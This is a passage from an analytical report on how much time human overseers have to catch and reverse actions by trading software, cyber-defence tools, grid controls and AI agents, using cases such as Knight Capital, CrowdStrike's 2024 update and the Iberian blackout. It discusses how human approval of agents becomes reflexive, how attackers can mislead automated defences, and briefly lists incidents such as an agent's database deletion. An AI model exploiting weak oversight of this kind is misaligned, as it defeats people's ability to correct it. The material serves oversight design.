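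*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* covers kill functions in Article 12, pre-trade controls in Article 15 and live monitoring in Article 16. The pre-trade controls include limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how many times a strategy can repeat without a person stepping in.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how firms should apply pre-trade controls, though it is not binding. It distinguishes a soft block, which warns traders but lets them proceed, from a hard block, which traders cannot override by themselves. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to get around one by splitting a large order. Firms should also check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent order. This check is meant to catch programs stuck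 in a loop, and it would have caught Power Peg as soon as the router sent more shares than the customer had ordered.

A kill function lets a firm immediately cancel orders that the exchange hasn't yet executed. It cannot undo completed trades, so it would have prevented Knight's future losses but not those of the preceding minutes.

The five-second rule applies to the alert. The UK kept the EU's requirement after Brexit, and the current *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms' monitoring to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. *General monitoring obligations*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, sets the same limit for exchanges and other trading venues. Firms must also have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after the alert, with no limit in seconds. At Knight's average rate of loss, the firm would have lost about $850,000 by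 the time a five-second alert arrived. If a person had then taken three minutes to read it and disconnect the router, Knight would have lost another $31 million.

### When an exchange can cancel a trade

Trades are easier to reverse than a crash, and exchanges can cancel trades made by mistake, but a firm may have less time than it expects. American share trades settle one business day after the parties agree to them. The parties are bound as soon as they trade, however, and the day before settlement is only for delivering shares and money.

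Exchanges cancel trades mainly when the price was clearly wrong. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges cancelled share trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at about 2:40 p.m., so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price could not have the sale cancelled. CME Group called for exchanges to adopt uniform standards in advance, so traders would know which trades might be cancelled.

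A firm that trades far more than it intended, but at close to normal prices, has a weak case under such a test because the people on the other side of the trades can't know that the quantity was a mistake. Knight could close its positions only by trading again, and it bore the $460 million loss itself. Other investors had meanwhile traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted, and some gained while others lost.

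When an exchange cancels a trade, the loss may pass to someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a faulty program sells 1,000 shares at $10 when they are normally worth $40. A second trader buys them and resells them at $25, apparently making $15,000. The exchange then cancels the first sale, which returns the shares to the faulty program's owner, but lets the resale stand. The second trader now owes 1,000 shares, has to buy them at $40, and loses $15,000.

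### Which financial tasks leave time for review

Most of the work that banks give to AI agents happens before anyone trades. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how hard they are to undo. It rates drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, trades that the firm can still cancel as partially reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible.

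When an agent writes a research note that an analyst has to publish, its overseer has plenty of time to check the note. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, who can spend a day checking a draft without the bank lending anything in the meantime. Investment advice can also be checked at leisure until the client receives it. After that, the firm can send a correction, but the client may already have acted.

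A portfolio proposal can also wait for review, although prices may move in the meantime. If an agent recommends selling $1 million of shares and they fall by 2% while an adviser checks the proposal, the delay costs $20,000. That loss may be worth accepting to catch a serious mistake, and the adviser can decide in advance how long to wait.

Once an agent is executing orders, a person may have no time to approve each trade, as at Knight, where trades averaged about 1,500 per second. But a person can approve the parent order and its instructions before the first trade. In the Flash Crash, before 2:32, a reviewer could have seen the instruction to sell regardless of price and added a minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute. Either limit would have restrained the program without anyone having to watch it.

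A trader's approval of each order doesn't exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA says an order is algorithmic if software chooses its price, timing or quantity, even if a trader has to authorise it. An AI agent that proposes orders for a trader to confirm would therefore still need pre-trade limits.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

In a February briefing, ESMA (2026) noted that the use of AI in algorithmic trading is growing. Some firms, it said, use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often with no human involvement. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. The EU's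 AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

Hsu and colleagues describe two other regulators' positions, neither specific to trading. In April 2026 the American banking agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, and pointed banks to their wider risk management instead. In July the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a reference design in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. This design is closer to a pre-trade limit, because it can stop an action that no person has had time to consider.

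### Measuring whether approval is real

A bank can record that an employee approved every trade without knowing whether the employee looked at any of them. Hsu and colleagues therefore want banks to measure:

- how long reviewers take to approve a proposal
- how often they edit or reject one
- whether the screen shows them what the action will affect and what its consequences will be
- how good a sample of their reviews is
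- how many planted errors they catch, with the software blocking those actions before they do harm.

If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when needed, regardless of the bank's settings. Suppose an adviser approves 200 proposed trades a day, spends three seconds on each and never changes one. The proposals may all be good, so the speed alone proves little. But if the bank plants 20 wrong proposals and the adviser stops only four, the bank cannot rely on the adviser's approval to prevent losses.

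These measures are a proposal in a working draft, and nobody has yet established what approval time or rejection rate is good enough. Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds need field testing, and employees need protection from employers who might use the figures to punish them. They also leave open whether reviewers who catch planted errors would do as well with unusual cases in real work.

Tests of agents that hand a problem to a person would measure how long the person takes to acknowledge it and how long they take to gain "competent control", and would record what the agent does in the meantime. The two times can be very different. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and the router made most of its 4 million unwanted trades while staff were looking for the cause.

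## Cyber defence in which waiting for approval helps the attacker

Knight could have ended its losses by disconnecting its own router. A company has no equivalent way to stop an intruder in its network, whether the intruder is a criminal, a spy or, as Hugging Face found, another company's AI agents. If the company's defensive software waits for a person to approve its next step, the intruder continues during the wait.

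In cyber defence, the attacker determines how soon irreversible harm occurs. If a request to block an intruder waits ten minutes for approval, the intruder can use that time to copy customer records, and the defender cannot undo the theft. By contrast, a faulty change can sit in a coding agent's branch for a week without getting any worse.

The intruder also chooses when to start. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports that 88% of ransomware deployments happen outside business hours. Chance would explain much of that figure, because attacks at random times would fall outside business hours 70% of the time if those hours were 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, or 50 of the week's 168 hours. Whatever the cause, a person who approves actions only during office hours will be absent for most of these attacks.

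### How quickly intruders move

Most published timings come from companies that investigate break-ins for clients and also sell security products. These companies have a commercial reason to stress speed, and they mainly see their own clients' cases. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents. Sophos selected 661 cases, mostly from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

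| Source | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to a second system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
| Sophos | First access to an attempt on the servers that manage accounts | Median of 3.4 hours |
| Sophos | Start of the attack to data theft | 78.8 hours |
| Sophos | Time inside before detection | Median of 3 days |
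| Kutscher | Time inside before detection | Median of 14 days |

According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, the "fastest cases" in the second row are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. CrowdStrike also mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes, but such cases are too unusual to be the only ones a company plans for.

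Some criminals break in and then hand their access to a second group. Kutscher gives the median time before that hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The 22 seconds do not include the time the second group needs to do damage, but defenders have lost the hours they used to have before the hand-off.

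In slower attacks, the problem is detecting them in time. Sophos reports that attackers stole data 1.87 hours before they were detected. In a single attack that followed all of Sophos' figures, about 75 hours would pass between the attempt on the account servers and the theft. An alert on the first day would leave time for a person to approve every response. The median time to detection was two days where Sophos already monitored the client's network and five days where its incident-response team took the case.

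The vendors disagree about how much AI has sped up attacks. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike both say it has, but Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Those last two judgements concern 2025, however. In August 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) described AI as embedded across attackers' operations, so defenders may already have less time than the medians above.

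### Which defensive work can wait

The time available depends on the task:

| Task | Time available | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine or blocking an account | Seconds to minutes | Usually, by reconnecting the machine or unlocking the account |
| Installing a patch that closes a security flaw | Hours to days | Usually, by restoring the earlier version |
| Investigating what happened | Days | There is little to undo, but evidence can expire |

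Isolation cuts a machine off from the network. An employee whose laptop is isolated by mistake loses some working time, and a technician can reconnect it. Isolating a server by mistake may do far more harm, because every customer who depends on it loses service. Blocking an account can be just as urgent as isolating a machine. In one incident in the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike saw criminals steal data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

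The deadline for patching a flaw often depends on when somebody publishes a demonstration of how to exploit it. CrowdStrike found that, for flaws with a published demonstration, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of publication. A company that spends three days testing a patch will therefore be late for most of those attacks. Sometimes even patching immediately would be too late, since Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that attackers typically started before a patch existed.

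Yet many victims had months to act before they were attacked. In the 52 cases where Sophos could identify the flaw that attackers had used, the median gap between the supplier's patch or warning and the attack was 322 days. One flaw accounted for two-thirds of those cases, so the median is a poor guide to flaws in general, but a person would have had ample time to review those patches.

An investigation has a less obvious deadline, because old records are deleted. Sophos found firewalls that kept their records for only seven days by default, and some for 24 hours. If an intruder has been inside for 14 days, the median Mandiant reported, a seven-day record no longer covers the first week, including the break-in. Investigators may then never learn how the intruder got in, however long they spend on the remaining records.

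### Deciding before the attack

For decisions that cannot wait for a person, Ghanem (2026) proposes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone accountable for the outcome set an *action envelope* in advance, specifying what the software may do by itself and within what limits. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software takes these actions immediately, but a supervisor can stop it, and people check a sample of the actions afterwards. Any other action needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the software must not take it.

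Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it, which is close to the slack formula. When the person needs longer, the organisation cannot have someone approve each action, so it must choose between an envelope and leaving the action unautomated. He would let software isolate a production machine without a person's approval only if the company has tested the machine's automatic restoration. He also reserves some decisions for people however urgent they seem, such as changing the envelope or retraining a detection model on data that an attacker may have influenced.

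He gives no numerical limits, so the following ones are invented. A company with 2,000 office laptops lets its security software isolate them under these rules:

- The software may isolate laptops but not servers.
- It may isolate no more than 20 laptops in any twelve hours.
- Each laptop reconnects after four hours unless an analyst extends the isolation.
- The analyst on duty receives every alert and can reconnect a laptop or switch the function off.

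Suppose an intruder gets into a laptop at night and will reach a second machine after 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average. The software raises an alert after one minute. If an analyst has to approve the isolation, opens the alert 25 minutes later and needs 15 minutes to check it, then

$$29 - (1 + 25 + 15) = -12 \text{ minutes}.$$

If the software isolates the laptop as soon as it raises the alert, it has 28 minutes to spare. Even then, it would be too late against an attacker who matched the record breakout time of 27 seconds.

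The limits also cap the harm from mistakes. If all 20 isolations are false alarms and nobody reviews them, employees lose at most 80 hours of laptop use. The company might accept that to stop one real intrusion.

But the four-hour limit works only if there are enough analysts. If the software isolates all 20 laptops at once, one analyst who spends 15 minutes on each can check 16 before the time runs out. The last four reconnect unchecked, perhaps with an intruder still in them, just as an unreviewed payment goes through when a bank's hold expires. Two analysts would finish in two and a half hours. The company could instead keep every laptop isolated until somebody has checked it, but false alarms would then interrupt work for longer.

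The cap of 20 protects employees from false alarms, but it can also delay the response to a real attack. In an attack on 50 laptops, the software would have to ask before isolating the twenty-first. Somebody with authority to raise the limit must therefore be reachable at night, or the other 30 laptops will stay connected while the software waits for approval.

### An update withdrawn in 78 minutes

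The faulty update that CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 is a hard case for deciding what counts as "reversible". The company's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can watch for malicious programs and block them. People, not an AI agent, prepared and released the update, but they sent it through a system built to deliver updates quickly.

CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update for its Falcon software. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, without stages so that it could keep up with new threats. Customers who stayed on older versions still got the new rules.

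CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new rule that made Falcon examine the 21st item in a list, when Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of this type had worked because none of them used the 21st item. The program that checked new rules didn't catch the mistake because it was also designed for a list of 21 items.

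The file went out at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In those 78 minutes it crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. That is an average of

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000}{78} \approx 103{,}000 \text{ devices per minute}.$$

If the devices crashed at a steady rate, a team that withdrew the file within five minutes would still have left about half a million of them down.

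Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later, but it didn't repair those that already had it. They had to connect to the internet to get the good file, which would normally have been delivered by the same software that had failed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround for machines that kept crashing before they could download it.

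CrowdStrike and its customers first repaired machines manually and brought many back within hours. The company introduced automated methods on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was more than 97% of the number before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so recovery among those that did was probably slower than they suggest.

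An envelope that allowed any update CrowdStrike could withdraw within two hours would have permitted this one. Requiring customers' machines to be working again within two hours would have ruled it out, but only if somebody had tested recovery on a machine that could not stay running, since a test on a healthy machine would have passed. Ghanem's condition that restoration must be tested is therefore harder to meet than it first appears.

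### What a staged release would have bought

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited two hours before sending it to the rest. If it had found and withdrawn the fault in the same 78 minutes, the other 99% would have had

$$120 - 78 = +42 \text{ minutes}$$

of slack. About 80,000 devices would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike might have taken longer to notice with fewer customers calling, but machines that disappear soon after an update are a conspicuous signal if somebody is watching for it.

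Staging an update makes most customers wait for its protection. On 19 July the wait would have done little harm, because the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. Waiting would do more harm if criminals were already using a technique that the new rules could block. In that case, a company could shorten the wait to 15 minutes and still spare most customers from a fault that crashes machines immediately.

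CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. Each new file goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, and the company waits after each step to see how the machines behave. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

### How much to leave to the software

Several companies and commentators consider human approval unworkable in cyber defence. SecureWorld says defenders can no longer rely on decisions made at human speed, and Palo Alto Networks wants security teams to contain threats "at machine speed". Google Cloud (2026) calls human-speed sorting of alerts obsolete because of the 22-second hand-off. Ghanem expects organisations, whatever their policy, to remove an approval step that slows a defence able to act in seconds.

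There is a good case for acting on laptops and accounts without waiting for approval. An analyst who has to wake up, read an alert and decide will often need longer than CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes. There are also too many leads for anyone to read. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports that the company's threat-hunting team sorts more than 14 million leads a day, which result in about 36,000 warnings to customers a year, or roughly 100 a day.

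The case for acting without approval is much weaker for patches and investigations, where people often have days. Automation can still help with the work. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched software for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. They found 54 of 63 flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those, or about 37. Because they produced no acceptable patch for the other 17 or so, a company that wanted to install every patch such a system wrote would need good tests first.

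The other side worries about false alarms. Suppose software isolated a machine by mistake on just one in 100,000 of the same 14 million leads. That would be 140 mistaken isolations a day, more than the 100 or so likely incidents, so most isolations would affect healthy machines. CrowdStrike itself lists a surge of false alarms, along with crashes, among the failures that staged release should contain.

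A second automatic check could reduce false alarms without making anyone wait, if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first check wrongly flags one in 1,000 healthy laptops each day, or two a day in a company with 2,000. If the second wrongly agrees once in 100 times, the company wrongly isolates one laptop about every 50 days. If both checks rely on the same model and the second wrongly agrees half the time, the company wrongly isolates one every day. Ghanem wants companies to plant errors to measure how often the checks make the same mistakes, and to repeat the measurement whenever they change a model. CrowdStrike's checking program had a simpler version of this flaw, because it shared the wrong assumption it should have caught.

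Attackers can also exploit an automatic defence. Ghanem warns that they look for its mistakes, and that they can mislead or corrupt a system that has learned what normal activity looks like. An attacker could deliberately cause a false alarm by making a healthy server look infected, so that the company's own software takes it offline. In the example above, the rule against isolating servers would prevent this, and the cap of 20 would limit how many laptops could be isolated in the same way. The analyst's off switch would help only if it did not depend on the misled system, which is why Ghanem wants the power to halt the software to be separate from it.

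## Real-time control of power grids and other physical systems

Physics determines how fast a fault spreads through a power grid, whereas in cyber defence the attacker sets the pace. Some grid faults spread in less time than the four seconds Boeing allowed its pilots, while others leave operators hours to respond. The time an AI agent's overseer would have therefore depends on which part of the grid's control the agent takes over.

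### Control in layers

A power grid must keep supply equal to demand at every moment and voltage within limits at every point. Engineers divide this work into layers by speed. The frequency-control timings below come from *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025).

| Layer | Speed | What happens | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective devices | Milliseconds | A device disconnects a line, transformer or generator when a reading passes a limit | The limit, in advance |
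| Automatic frequency control | Starts within 2 seconds and may take 30 to reach full effect | Generators change their output when the frequency drifts from 50 cycles per second | The rules and reserves, in advance |
| Operators in a control room | Minutes to hours | Staff switch lines, change exports and start power stations | Each action |

An engineer would have the evening to check an agent's draft of tomorrow's generating schedule. If an agent decided when a protective device should trip, nobody could review the decision before it took effect. An agent that switched lines for the operators would allow a review time between these two. A person could reverse a switch quickly, but might need several minutes to see how it had affected the rest of the grid.

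### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left around 50 million people without power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected, among other factors. AI did not cause the blackout, but the case is useful because investigators have reconstructed its timing to the second.

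The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded but can produce it when lightly loaded, so taking load off the lines tends to raise the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

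Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so whenever a plant produced less, it absorbed less and the voltage rose.

From 12:03, the grid's voltage, frequency and power flows oscillated for about five minutes. Bialek reports that investigators traced this to the controls of a renewable plant. Another oscillation, in which Iberian generators swung against those of eastern Europe, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France, disconnected some shunt reactors and switched a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. The oscillations died down, but all of these measures except the change to the link also raised the voltage.

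At about 12:26 Red Eléctrica ordered more conventional generation in the south, according to Enlit. Conventional power stations can adjust the reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. The quickest one needed about 90 minutes to warm up, as Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reported, and the grid collapsed about seven minutes after the order:

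$$7 - 90 = -83 \text{ minutes}.$$

Ordering the plant at 12:03 would still have been too late, because the operators would have had to order it by about 11:03. There had been warnings by then. The grid had gone through smaller oscillations that morning, and its voltage had been swinging more widely since about nine. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that high voltage had already disconnected some customers at around 10:30 and that the operators did not move to a more cautious way of running the grid. It also asks why they did not start hydroelectric plants, which start much faster.

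Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and generating companies have an interest in showing that the grid operator could have done more. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), has the opposite interest and blames power stations that absorbed too little reactive power and plants that disconnected when they should have stayed on. The European investigators, whose panel was led by experts from two unaffected countries, found fault with both the generators' performance and the arrangements for controlling voltage.

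### Seventy-eight seconds

By 12:32 the grid looked calm. The oscillations had subsided, and the voltage on the main network, nominally 400 kilovolts (kV), was below 420 kV. The first and second-last times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the last from Morão's *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026), and the rest from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
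|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in the network |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
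| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:30 | The collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in the 78 seconds after 12:32:00.

The operators could still connect more shunt reactors, which was faster than starting a power station. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, and the rest could have absorbed more reactive power. But staff had to decide which reactors to connect and switch them by hand, and they ran out of time. Some of the reactors were off because operators had disconnected them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low.

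Suppose an operator had noticed the rise after 20 seconds, taken 30 seconds to choose the reactors and 40 to connect them. With 78 seconds available, the operator would have been 12 seconds late. The real deadline was probably earlier, because the disconnections fed on one another once they had started. If the reactors had to be on before the Granada transformer tripped at 12:32:57, the same operator would have been

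$$57 - (20 + 30 + 40) = -33 \text{ seconds}$$

from preventing the collapse.

The operators could have prevented the blackout more easily in the preceding half hour, when they still had time to reconsider each measure against the oscillations. They needed to know whether each measure would stop the oscillations and how much room it would leave for the voltage to rise. An overseer checking an AI agent's switching would have the same problem, because an action could succeed at its immediate task and still leave the grid unable to survive the next disturbance.

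The speed of switching can make that harder to see. In one ten-minute period that day, according to EPRI, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and changed the voltage settings of direct-current links twice. That is 24 actions, or one every 25 seconds on average. Control rooms commonly use software that tests what would happen if a line or power station failed, but it tends to run only every five, ten or fifteen minutes. Even if it ran every five minutes, operators switching at that speed could take 12 actions between results. EPRI did not know which tools Red Eléctrica used or what they showed. It says operators usually wait between switching actions to see their effect, and an agent that could switch faster than a person would need a rule that made it wait too.

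### Automatic devices that helped the collapse

The European panel recommends that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. The technology is established, and EPRI says France's grid operator uses it for about half of its such equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, faster than a control-room team could have made 35 separate decisions. The switching helped prevent a collapse.

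The Iberian grid had many automatic devices, and some of them made the April 2025 collapse worse. A generator's protective device disconnects the generator when the voltage is too high, to prevent damage. Power Magazine reports that some devices were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its main-network side was 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV for that network.

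The grid's last automatic defence didn't help either. It disconnects customers in stages when generation falls short and the frequency drops. It worked as intended on 28 April, but engineers had designed it for a different failure. Disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, which EPRI warns tends to raise the voltage and speed the collapse on a grid with too little voltage control.

An engineer who compared the generators' trip limits with the rules in March would have had weeks to get the limits corrected. Similarly, someone at Knight could have compared its eight servers before trading began. The panel wants grid operators to verify such settings and to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before several faulty settings act together.

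Some of Spain's grid controls were slow by design. Morão reports that Red Eléctrica emailed renewable plants instructions about reactive power and gave them a few days to carry them out. Portugal's operator sends settings directly to plants' control systems. No Portuguese generator disconnected before 12:33:18, which Morão takes as evidence that direct control works. The comparison is suggestive, but the trouble began in southern and western Spain, so Portugal's plants may not have faced the same conditions. Portugal still lost power when the Spanish grid failed.

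### Slower processes that an AI can run

Cooling a data centre is a much more forgiving task. In 2016 Google used an AI system to recommend cooling settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. In August 2018 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible changes would affect energy use, and chose among the changes that met its safety limits.

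The system discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control system then checked each instruction against limits that the operators had set. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time, without diagnosing a fault first. Together these safeguards resemble an action envelope with a person watching.

Suppose a bad setting lets the cooling water warm by 1°C every four minutes, and the servers can tolerate another 5°C. That gives the operator 20 minutes. If she notices after six minutes, spends five working out that the setting is wrong and takes one minute switching out of AI control, she has eight minutes left. But the AI would have acted at least twice more in those 12 minutes, and without the limits it could have used up the 5°C margin faster.

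A more recent trial involved an even slower step in the process. In July 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to test Genie, generative AI software from the company OATI, on reports of out-of-service power lines and other equipment. Engineers had been searching these reports for keywords and reading the notes themselves. Genie was to scan the reports and summarize them for the engineers, with more automation possible later if the trial went well. An engineer can compare a summary with the original reports before acting on it, so for planned maintenance there would often be hours to correct a mistake. If the software later switched equipment itself, the time available for correction would depend on what the equipment did.

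In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The American agency CISA led the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is written for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The dangers it lists include models that gradually stop matching the process they describe, and AI that bypasses safety procedures.

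The agencies want people to stay in the loop and remain responsible for safety, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. This advice suits a task like CAISO's. But a protective device has to act too quickly for a person to be in the loop, and a language model would be the wrong replacement, which leaves a conventional device with fixed limits that engineers have tested. An AI agent could still propose new limits, provided someone reviewed them before they took effect.

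The difficulty with drift is detecting it. Suppose an agent learned to run a new pump, and the pump loses 1% of its capacity each month. After a year the agent's predictions could be about 12% too high, although no single day's error would have looked alarming. Comparing the predictions with measurements each month would catch the change while the plant still had plenty of margin.

### Automatic shutdown and its cost

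Long before AI agents, engineers had a rule that protective action should be automatic if operators cannot reliably respond in time. Nuclear power stations apply this rule to reactor shutdown. When a measurement such as pressure or neutron activity passes a set limit, the protection system inserts the control rods within seconds, without waiting for approval. Operators can also shut the reactor down themselves, but safety does not depend on their acting first.

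This rule suits shutdowns because stopping is usually the safe choice, and a false alarm loses the company electricity and money. A grid has no equally safe way to stop, since disconnecting a power station or a city can endanger the rest of the network. Automatic grid protection therefore needs more careful design than a single off switch.

People still have work to do after a successful shutdown. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of a fault in its cooling system. The fuel kept producing heat, as it always does after a shutdown, and cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. Misled by their instruments, the operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted over the following hours. The operators had far more time than a pilot would, but like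 the Lion Air 610 crew, they lacked the right diagnosis.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). People who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill, yet designers expect them to take over when the automatic system fails, which is when the process is most likely to behave strangely. They also need time to learn the state of the process. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An overseer who took over a grid from an AI agent at the start of a cascade like Spain's would have 78 seconds.

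Practice can restore some of the skill. EPRI says that Europe has no common standard for training grid operators, that some operators learn entirely on the job, and that existing simulators cannot reproduce how modern grids behave. Restoring the Iberian grid also took skills that operators rarely use. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and the transmission network was not fully back until about four the next morning. The European panel wants grid companies and power producers to rehearse restoration together at least every three years, which at the minimum would give an operator about ten rehearsals in a thirty-year career.

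## What the cases share and what they imply for oversight design

Overseers of AI agents often have more time than the 737 MAX pilots had, but in most of the cases so far they responded too late. The table compares the two crashes with the cases from coding, AI companies, trading, cyber defence and physical control. An asterisk marks an estimate or a figure from an invented example.

| Case | Time to irreversible harm | Detection lag | Time to understand | Time to act | Could anyone undo the harm? | Slack |
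|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | About 8 minutes* | Moments | Not reached | Seconds* | No | Negative |
| Ethiopian 302 | Under 6 minutes* | Moments | More than 17 seconds | Seconds for the switches, but the stabilizer stayed out of position | No | Negative |
| Faulty code in a branch | As long as nobody merges it | Minutes to days* | An hour* | Minutes* | Yes | Positive |
| Replit database deletion | None, since the records were recoverable | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, by rollback | Positive |
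| Hugging Face breach | 14 days | None | 22 days | Up to 10 more days | No | −8 days at best |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Immediate | 18 minutes | 2.5 hours, including acting | Included | No | −168 minutes |
| Australian Medicare portal | Immediate | 54 days | Not reported | Not reported | No | −54 days at best |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes | 89 minutes | 45 minutes, including acting | Included | No | −45 minutes |
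| Flash Crash | Under 13 minutes* | Minutes* | Almost five months | Five seconds for the automatic halt | Partly | Negative for people |
| Intruder in a laptop | 29 minutes | 26 minutes* | 15 minutes* | Seconds* | Not if data is stolen | −12 minutes* |
| CrowdStrike update | Immediate | 78 minutes for the whole response | Included | Included | The crashes, but not the lost work | −78 minutes |
| Iberian blackout | 57 seconds | 20 seconds* | 30 seconds* | 40 seconds* | No | −33 seconds* |
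| Data-centre cooling | 20 minutes* | 6 minutes* | 5 minutes* | 1 minute* | Yes | +8 minutes* |

Times run from the start of the fault, except for Hugging Face, where they run from the 27 June alert, and Knight, where they run from the first warning email. The starting point doesn't affect slack, because a later start shortens the time available and the response time by the same amount. Where harm began immediately, slack is measured to the first harm, and a faster response could still have limited later harm.

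More time did not reliably produce positive slack. OpenAI's staff had two weeks after an alert and missed the deadline by at least eight days, while the cooling operator has 20 minutes and finishes with eight minutes to spare. In all three cases with positive slack, somebody could restore the earlier state before the damage became permanent. The table can't show how often oversight fails, because incidents that people catch in time seldom become public.

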